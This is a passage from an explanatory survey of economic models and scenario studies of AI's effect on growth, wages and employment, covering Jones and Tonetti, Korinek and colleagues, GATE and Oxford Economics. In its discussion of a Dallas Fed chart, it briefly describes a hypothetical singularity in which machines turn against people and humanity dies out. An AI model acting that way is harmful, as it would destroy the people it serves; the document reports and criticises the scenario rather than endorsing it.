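Y^((s−1)/s) = a × Y₀^((s−1)/s) + b × Y₁^((s−1)/s)

where Y is total output, Y₀ and Y₁ are the outputs of the two groups, and a and b measure their importance. With s at 0.5 the exponents all equal −1, and the equation becomes

1/Y = a/Y₀ + b/Y₁.

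Let a and b both be one half, and let each group start with an output of 1, so that Y is also 1. If machines multiply Y₁ by 10, total output rises to 1.82. If they multiply it by 1,000, the total rises to 1.998. Even an infinite Y₁ would raise the total only to 2, because output from the other tasks is unchanged. If s were 1 or above, there would be no such limit.

The same equation gives the gain for any s below one. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total costs equals its term's share of the right-hand side. Call the second group's cost share x. As Y₁ becomes infinite its term falls to zero, which leaves a fraction 1−x of the original sum. Converting that sum back into output gives

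new output / old output = (1/(1−x))^(s/(1−s)).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and labour receives about two thirds of GDP. If half of paid work is cognitive, meaning that a person could do it remotely on a computer, then x for cognitive labour is one third.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (x = 2%) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
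| All cognitive labour (x = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

These are one-time rises in GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, free and unlimited software would add less to GDP than half a year of ordinary growth. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay on AI and the economy also puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labour at 19 percent, but it counts that labour as half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent if the elasticity, s, is 0.2.

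Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 for two reasons. First, a review of economy-wide estimates for capital and labour found an average elasticity of 0.3, though recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Second, the elasticity between tasks should be lower than these figures, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by handing whole tasks to machines.

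Their other evidence is the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, reported a fall from 3 to 2 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with s below one. But the share rose in the late 1990s, when computers were also rapidly getting cheaper. A cheap technology can evidently take a growing share of income for a while, as firms find new uses for it, and spending on AI data centres is now rising in the same way.

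### Baumol's cost disease and cheap goods

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a Beethoven quartet still took four musicians as long to play as when Beethoven wrote it. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same happens to nursing, teaching and other services that are hard to speed up. As long as people keep buying these services, they take up a growing share of spending and employment. This is the Baumol effect that the OECD's economists described, also called Baumol's cost disease.

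The cost disease can end a boom even if technological progress doesn't slow. Suppose half an economy's workers make goods and the other half provide care, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and care is 0.5. Productivity in goods rises by 20 percent a year, while productivity in care stays constant.

| Year | Share of workers and spending in goods | Total output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
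|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 29% | 2.0 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.0 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 6% | 3.5 | 1.1% |

After 30 years, a worker in the goods industry produces 237 times as much as at the start, but 94 percent of workers provide care. Total output can never exceed four times its original level.

Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending when they calculate real GDP. In year 30 of the example, goods productivity is still rising by 20 percent a year, but goods make up only 6 percent of spending, so they add just over one percentage point to growth. The low weight is reasonable because a price measures what one more unit is worth to a buyer, and someone who can already generate any film for a few cents gains little from generating a thousand more.

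However, prices do not measure what people would have paid for the first few units. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from a chatbot for almost nothing might have paid hundreds of dollars for it. If the diagnosis replaces a visit to a doctor, measured GDP could even fall. Moll and Imas note that GDP may miss part of AI's benefit for this kind of reason. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more to people than any effect on growth. People's lives could therefore improve a lot even if a forecast of slow GDP growth is correct.

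### How much past growth came from automation

The examples so far use invented rates of progress. Jones and Tonetti estimated the actual rates since 1950 by dividing TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = B + k × G

Here B is the growth from people getting better at their tasks and from anything else that affects every task. G is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and k is capital's share of income. G is multiplied by k because the machines' faster improvement helps only with the tasks that machines do.

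Official statistics give TFP growth and k. To find B and G, Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no agency records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 tasks essential to each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how much of each task machines performed at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

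Automation lets the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. With s at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year should raise labour productivity by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 percent, which leaves about −0.1 percent a year for B. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so G is about 3.6 percentage points. On these figures, people have barely improved at a given task in 70 years, apart from gains through education, which the official statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate of today would write a much better essay than a graduate of 1950 if neither had a computer.

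This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. Nobody has yet tested the assumption on industry data.

In the model, smooth automation also brings no gain at the moment it happens. A firm replaces a worker as soon as the machine costs the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

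To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. TFP growth in private business would have been at least 1.0 percentage point lower, a loss of 87 percent of the total. If tasks had stopped moving to machines in 1987, the loss would have been 57 percent for motor vehicles, 50 percent for retail and software, and 20 percent for computers, where machines improved very quickly at the tasks they already did.

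The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, which would mean that productivity apart from automation fell for 70 years. The figure depends even more on when tasks were automated. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their yearly advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation no longer explains past growth. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. That draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation, so the estimate had changed by March.

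### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti then added feedback to the model to simulate the future. Research uses the same tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation makes ideas cheaper to produce. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. But new ideas also get harder to find, at a rate that matches Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 3 for the whole economy.

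In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pace continues | Computer-industry pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people (G) | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
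| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

If the past pace continues, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. At the computer-industry pace, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even with such strong feedback, the explosion takes about 40 years because growth depends heavily on the shrinking set of tasks that people still do.

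The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, twice the actual US rate, as if computer-like progress had already reached every industry. If that progress spread gradually instead, growth would reach nearly 10 percent later than 2040.

These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which its title page labels preliminary. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed slightly faster growth if the past continues (2.3, 2.6 and then 3.0 percent) and much faster growth in the fast case (4.7, 7.3 and then 13.0 percent). A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, which describes a later version of the paper, dates the 13 percent to 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity should slow growth if nothing else changes, so other inputs have probably changed too. In a few months, the fast-case forecast for growth in 2040 rose from just under 10 percent to 13 percent.

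The strength of the feedback in the last row works like the sum in the condition of Davidson and colleagues: above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, and provided that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at

F × n / (1−F)

where F is the strength of the feedback and n is population growth, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1 percent a year. With F at 0.95, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. The simulation that continues the past therefore also ends in extraordinary growth, only much later. With F at 0.9 the figure would be 9 percent, and with F just above 1 there would be no steady rate at all. Past data cannot fix F precisely enough to choose among these futures, but they all look much the same for the next few decades.

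### Three possible endings

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually take over the last few human tasks. If they do, growth explodes, as in the models of full automation, and all income goes to the owners of capital. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk on the January draft, puts infinite income about two centuries away in the simulation where past trends continue.

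If people always do some essential tasks, growth speeds up at first and later slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year, by their own judgement. In this most extreme form of the cost disease, machines become so plentiful that their owners earn almost nothing from them, and nearly all income goes to workers. Only a small share of tasks needs to stay with people for this to happen, and the simulation sets that share at 3 percent.

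In an intermediate case, the human share keeps shrinking but never disappears. Capital's share of income stays at about 36 percent, and growth keeps rising because workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks. Whether growth explodes in such cases depends on the details, and Jones and Tonetti constructed versions with and without an explosion.

In the slow simulation, all three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Economists can therefore forecast 2040 without settling the question of the last tasks, at least if automation continues at its past pace. In the fast simulation, that question affects forecasts much sooner.

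Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. Sport differs from the others because people may keep doing it even after machines can do it better. Computers have long beaten the best human chess players, yet chess is more popular than ever, as Jones remarked in the 2025 talk. A football match is not an input to anything else, so keeping human players would not stop factories, laboratories or power stations from expanding. It would still slow GDP growth if people spent more and more of their income on watching them.

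### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In September 2026 Moll and Imas listed the assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth, such as the 10 to 15 percent a year suggested by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They accept that a standard textbook model can produce such growth, but argue that five conditions would have to hold at once, which they think unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent growth a more reasonable baseline, and have backed their scepticism with a bet.

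In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by 1−s. With s at 0.3 and human improvement of 0.5 percent a year, growth of 10 percent requires machines to take over 6.7 percent of the remaining human tasks throughout the economy every year, or half of them each decade. The estimated automation rate is 1.7 percent a year for private business since 1950 and 4.2 percent for the computer industry.

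Judging by past technologies, such a pace would be unusual. Chad Syverson, in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, agrees that firms are adopting AI faster, but notes that even a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would be substantial. Earlier general-purpose technologies brought growth of more than 2.5 percent for a decade or longer. Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for them.

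Adapting AI to a particular task can also carry a fixed cost. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models the cost of training or fine-tuning a system for each task, and finds that AI's advantage over workers depends on how much of the task there is to do. A bank that checks millions of documents can spread the cost across them, but a small firm with an unusual filing system can't. General-purpose agents need less preparation for each new job, so they should reduce this fixed cost, which is the condition most likely to change as AI improves.

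**Continued high spending on automated goods and services.** In the example of goods and care, spending shifted away from automated goods, and growth fell from 9.3 to 1.1 percent even though technology kept improving at the same pace. Moll and Imas suggest that spending could shift to messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. The falling share of income that goes to computers supports their view. AI's share could rise for longer if AI replaced labour across many industries, because new uses could then increase the share faster than lower prices reduced it. This would require the first condition to hold.

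All the income from production goes to someone, so mass automation need not reduce total demand if the owners of machines receive that income and spend or invest it, though many people may be much poorer. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, cites the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass automation would take away the incomes of the people who buy its products. In its simple form, his argument overlooks the income that goes to owners. In June 2026, Imas and Philip Trammell discussed with the podcaster Patel why they think a collapse of demand is unlikely.

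A subtler version of the bottleneck argument involves the incentive to innovate. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, points out that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, which could reduce the returns to further AI innovation. This matters less if growth is fast. If consumption fell from 80 to 50 percent of output while output grew by 20 percent a year, consumer spending would exceed its original level in less than three years. But growth may never reach that speed if the market for new products looks too small at the start.

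Diane Coyle raises a related objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). Nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what they would want it for. Growth in past revolutions came partly from products that met needs in new ways. A forecast based only on costs can't show whether AI will lead to such products, so it could be too high or too low.

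**No cyber incidents that destroy much economic value.** An attack that wiped out 5 percent of output would cut that year's growth from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. For growth to stay lower, large attacks would have to recur, or fear of them would have to slow adoption. In Jones's account, output depends on every link in the chain of production, so machines must improve nearly all the links before growth takes off. An attacker needs to damage only one, for example by hacking the financial system, so the harms could arrive before most of the gains.

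**Explosive technological progress because AI automates research.** The evidence reviewed above does not settle whether AI can speed up software research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Research in the wider economy has its own weak links. Jones observes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that solves famous open problems has taken over some of that judgement in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Drug trials and field experiments still take time, however clever their designers are.

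This last condition is also less necessary than the others. The earlier example produced growth of 22 percent with full automation of production and technology improving by only 2 percent a year. Explosive research matters most when automation is incomplete, because it could speed up the automation that remains.

The five conditions for double-digit growth are not independent, so having to meet them all makes such growth less unlikely than it looks. AI good enough to take over half of all human tasks in a decade would very probably be able to do a great deal of research too. With an 80 percent chance for each condition, the chance of all five would be 33 percent if they were independent, but 80 percent if they always held or failed together. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first condition.

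### Ways around the bottlenecks

The elasticity is uncertain, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from automating all cognitive labour from 19 to 238 percent. Estimates based on past machinery may also be a poor guide to AI. In the model of Lashkari and colleagues, how easily AI substitutes for labour depends on which tasks firms choose to automate, so it can change as AI gets cheaper. Firms can usually substitute more over 20 years than over two, since they have time to design new products and buildings to suit what has become cheap.

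The formula behind those gains also holds the output of all other tasks constant, but people who no longer do cognitive work could move to the tasks that limit output. If all the freed resources moved and were as productive as those already there, the gain would be (1/(1−x))^(1/(1−s)). For cognitive labour with s at 0.3, this raises the gain from 19 to 78 percent. The higher figure is an upper limit before any new investment, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician and an extra electrician needs tools. Even so, the 19 percent estimate describes an economy that has barely begun to adjust. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move between tasks, so this objection doesn't apply to their growth forecasts.

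Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model come from a single stock and improve machines at every task in the same proportion. Real firms would aim research at the tasks that hold up production, since that is where the profits are. The model also assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, but many people now work with AI. If AI made people much better at the remaining tasks, the assumed improvement of 0.5 percent a year would be too low, and growth would be higher even if those tasks never disappeared.

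Coey also suggests treating AI agents as a separate kind of digital worker, whose numbers grow with investment, and separating ideas about AI from other ideas so that AI can improve itself. Davidson and colleagues' model already makes that separation, and it can still produce a growth explosion with bottlenecks added if automation is fast enough. Coey grants that these changes are far easier to suggest than to build into a model. Until someone calibrates such a model to historical data, nobody will know how much each change would add to growth.

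The most optimistic reply is that AI and robots will soon remove the human weak links. Bayesian Investor expects robots with the general abilities of a typical worker around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The elasticity between human and automated tasks would then hardly matter, because people would no longer do the tasks that limit output. On this view, the historical data are misleading because they end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can transfer learning between tasks had much effect on the economy.

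The objection to the data is sound, because a trend from the age of single-purpose machines can't show how fast general-purpose ones will spread. The 2030 date has much weaker support, largely AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and early demonstrations of robot dexterity. Replacing electricians would also take millions of reliable robots, and factories to build them. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, mainly in physical inputs such as energy. These inputs could expand faster than the human workforce if robots built the power stations, but each station would still need a site and a grid connection.

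## Scenario studies of the economy to 2030 and beyond

Economists use scenario studies because they do not know how fast machines will take over human tasks, or whether some tasks will always need people. They choose several sets of assumptions about AI, run each set through the same model and compare the resulting economies. Many studies leave readers to judge how likely the assumptions are, so an economist can publish a scenario without expecting it to happen. For example, Charles Jones thinks that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, but he co-wrote a scenario in which the US economy is growing by 15 percent a year at the start of 2030.

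*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents that scenario as the most extreme of three. To compare predictions that differ enormously and come from different models, the paper expresses each one as a set of values for the same few inputs. It attaches no probabilities to the results.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. Anthropic develops AI, so it gains if people believe that AI will matter a great deal. The estimate of how much work AI affects today also comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's own model. But the paper sets out every equation, and anyone can change the inputs in an online tool. The tool's public guide, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, lists criticisms by outside economists that the team has not yet addressed. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment,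 while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

### Five inputs and two groups of workers

The model builds on the task-based formula that Acemoglu used. Its first three inputs are the share of human work that AI can affect, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the productivity gain each time they use it. Multiplying them by labour's share of income, 60 percent, gives the approximate TFP gain. For the substantial scenario this is

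0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a 57 percent productivity gain. The other two inputs are the share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated task.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
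| Human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two inputs hardly change the TFP gain, but they help determine who receives it. When AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of machines, even if the switch saves the firm very little. Firms also need more machines, and in the substantial scenario the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than without AI. This is why a TFP gain of 3 percent raises GDP by 8 percent.

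Korinek and colleagues divide workers between cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of workers, and all other occupations, such as construction and cooking. In their model, AI directly affects only the cognitive group. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cognitive work can't easily replace physical work. As cognitive work becomes cheaper, the economy needs more builders and electricians, and their wages rise.

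Displaced cognitive workers therefore have to change occupation, which takes time. In normal times, only about one in seven people who find a job move between the two groups. The model matches this rate by making a job search outside a worker's own group 17 percent as effective as one within it. The substantial and extreme scenarios lower that figure to 8 and 4 percent, partly because so many people would be looking at once. Managers and professionals also switch less often than office and sales staff. Cognitive wages adjust slowly too, each year closing half the gap to the level at which firms would employ everyone. Firms lay people off until wages reach that level.

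### Three versions of 2030

The results below are for the start of 2030. The comparison is with an economy that grows by 2 percent a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
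| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years. Even in the substantial scenario, the middle one, growth reaches 5.4 percent, above the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Labour's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

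In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, so almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Pay also shifts from cognitive workers to other workers.

This scenario looked milder in the earlier task-based calculation, where a TFP gain of 13.4 percent over six years implied growth of 4 or 5 percent a year. In the full model, growth averages nearly 7 percent a year over the same period, because automation requires a capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, and the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so a year of ordinary growth would do little to rule out the extreme one.

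Nothing in the model implies that growth of 15 percent would last. Once AI did all cognitive work, further gains would have to come from doing the same tasks more cheaply, which adds less and less to output when physical work limits production. Machines that do physical work could keep growth high, but the model leaves them out, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Their extreme scenario is therefore a very large and rapid rise in the level of output, not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

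The results within each scenario depend heavily on two poorly known numbers. One is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. The paper assumes that a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged price, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

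The results also depend on how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if these wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they took seven years to adjust halfway, they would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

### The small effect of faster research

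Korinek and colleagues were surprised to find that faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

In the model, AI raises research spending by raising GDP, and a budget 32 percent larger can speed up research by at most 32 percent. The stock of ideas normally grows by 1.67 percent a year, so its growth could rise to at most about 2.2 percent. Growth averages 2.02 percent over the twelve months before 2030, mainly because the budget is still rising towards the 32 percent increase. New ideas also get harder to find, but this has little effect so soon. Most of the extra money arrives shortly before 2030, so the gains have little time to build up.

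The finding is little help in judging whether AI can speed up its own development, because new ideas in the model make people more productive but do not improve AI, and any self-improvement is already included in the assumed productivity gain per use. According to Anthropic's guide, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Korinek also co-authored the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which such self-improvement can produce explosive growth within six years. The new paper describes its estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

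### What 10,980 Americans expect

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. Respondents estimated when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how much people would use AI at work, how much time it saves, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues did not ask them to forecast GDP.

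The economists then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, all close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Among respondents, 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it would never make one. About 30 percent thought AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it.

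The match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the economists took some of the model's inputs from that scenario. They did so for inputs the survey didn't ask about, such as the supply of capital and the number of new tasks. The result also depends on which survey question is used. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the economists translated into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers estimated what share of their own working hours AI could handle by then, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure instead would cut the direct productivity gain by about 60 percent.

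### Paths to full automation

The earlier *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) looks further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to perform every task that people can. Its model ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and machines can do steadily harder tasks over time. The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a hardest human task.

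If there is no hardest task, some work always remains for people. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and growth stays at about 2 percent. If there is a hardest task, machines can eventually do it. Korinek and Suh assume this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another, a range from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

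Growth settles at 18 percent a year in both AGI scenarios. The timing of full automation does not affect that figure, which comes from the formula

growth = (output per unit of capital − impatience − depreciation) / η

where impatience is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a poor present and a rich future. With the values in the paper, this gives (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18. If a unit of capital produced 0.40 instead of 0.50 a year, growth would be 13 percent. People would also have to save 56 percent of everything the economy produced, far more than they do now.

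Wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, puts the fall at about 85 percent, but the starting values in Korinek and Suh's paper imply a fall of about 64 percent from today's wage.

Small changes to the model greatly change its results. When Korinek and Suh add a natural resource in fixed supply that earns 10 percent of income, growth eventually stops, even in the business-as-usual scenario. When they let machines do research, output can become infinite. The 18 percent figure is therefore for a world where machines can do everything except improve technology, and where land and minerals never run short.

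### Rival scenarios

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, links AI development to the economy in more detail. Investment pays for computing power, which makes AI more capable. AI then automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change the assumptions, including how well AI substitutes for people and how costly it is to expand production quickly.

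With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible. Growth is this high mainly because a single imaginary planner, who knows in advance how well AI will work, decides all investment. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, about 20 times what the largest technology companies have bet so far. The assumption that software can replace people in every task without robots also raises growth, while leaving out progress in other technologies lowers it.

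Epoch AI added three optional features that slow growth in *GATE*: investors who are unsure what AI will achieve, developers who cannot capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who cannot easily change jobs. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the model still ignores regulation, law and social resistance, which matter most if AI does not take off. *GATE* is therefore more useful for testing how much each obstacle it includes slows growth than for predicting a growth rate.

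In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a much simpler exercise, Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which extends a chart of US income per person to 2050 along four lines. The first continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which would leave people about 3 percent richer than the trend would. The other two show a technological singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence. In the benign version, scarcity ends and income rises sharply. In the other, machines turn against people, humanity dies out and income falls to zero.

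Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for either extreme and labelled both lines hypothetical. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that the lines were not based on any model or data. This is accurate, so their shape and timing carry no information. But the chart does include human extinction, which Korinek and colleagues leave out.

*The economic impact of AI*, by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, gives a far narrower range. In its central case, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade. It also has three alternative scenarios. In Breakthrough, firms adopt AI quickly and workers find new jobs easily. In Disruption, productivity gains are similar, but many displaced workers remain unemployed. In Disappointment, AI falls short of what financial markets already expect. By 2060, GDP in the G7 group of large rich economies is 8 percent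 higher in Breakthrough and 4 percent lower in Disappointment.

An 8 percent gain by 2060 adds only about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario reaches a gain of that size by 2030, but they measure it against an economy without AI, while Oxford Economics' central case already includes some benefit from AI.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared five published scenarios for world income, ranging from an intelligence explosion to extinction. They concluded that the results differ mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The same disagreement explains much of the variation in the table below.

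| Study | Assumption that drives the result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | How much cognitive work AI does by 2030 | US GDP 1.6 to 32 percent higher in 2030; growth of 2.4 to 15.4 percent |
| Korinek and Suh | Whether machines can eventually do every task | Growth of 2 to 18 percent a year |
| *GATE* | How much the world invests in AI, and whether software alone can replace workers | Depends on the user's settings; 23 percent growth in 2027 by default |
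| Wynne and Derr | Whether machines surpass human intelligence, and whether they are benign | From zero income to the end of scarcity by 2050 |
| Oxford Economics | How fast firms adopt AI and how easily workers change jobs | G7 GDP 4 percent lower to 8 percent higher in 2060 |

### Uses and limits of scenarios

Scenarios are useful mainly because they turn a dispute about growth into a dispute about things people can measure. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* takes this approach to the gap between Acemoglu's figure, a gain of less than 1 percent in a decade, and Korinek's, 18 percent a year, starting with which jobs AI can automate. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising. Other shocks could hide the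 early signs in GDP, so these measures may give a clearer warning than growth itself.

Scenarios also help governments prepare for futures they consider unlikely. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible futures for policymakers, grouped by whether progress in AI slows, continues or takes off. A department can check whether its plans would work in each future without first agreeing on the odds. Peter McCrory, one of Korinek's co-authors, told Axios that people have some control over which future arrives. This is another reason to avoid fixed probabilities, since people may act on a warning and prevent the outcome.

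However, readers tend to supply the missing probabilities themselves, often by assuming that the middle case is the most likely. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* called the extra 0.3 points a year the "realistic middle path", and Thornhill, in *Who’s right about AI*, called it the central forecast. Wynne and Derr had encouraged that reading by describing it as more reasonable than the extremes. But it is in the middle of the chart only because the lines around it show infinite wealth and extinction. They took the 0.3 points from the bottom of a range of Goldman Sachs estimates that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. An extra 1.5 points a year would make people 16 percent richer after a decade than they would otherwise be, compared with 3 percent for an extra 0.3 points.

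It would be a mistake to average the three Anthropic Institute scenarios as if their odds were known. With equal odds for each, the average GDP gain in 2030 would be 14 percent. With odds of 70, 25 and 5 percent, from the mildest scenario to the most extreme, it would be 4.8 percent, and the extreme scenario would still account for a third of that gain. Nothing in the model favours either set of odds. Other researchers have asked experts how likely various AI capability scenarios are, which at least makes the judgement explicit.

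The apparent range of outcomes also depends on which cases a study includes. AI raises GDP in all three Anthropic Institute scenarios, and the smallest gain is 1.6 percent. The inputs allow AI to be useless but not harmful, so they cannot produce a loss. Oxford Economics includes a case in which AI disappoints investors and lowers GDP, and the Dallas chart includes one in which output falls to zero.

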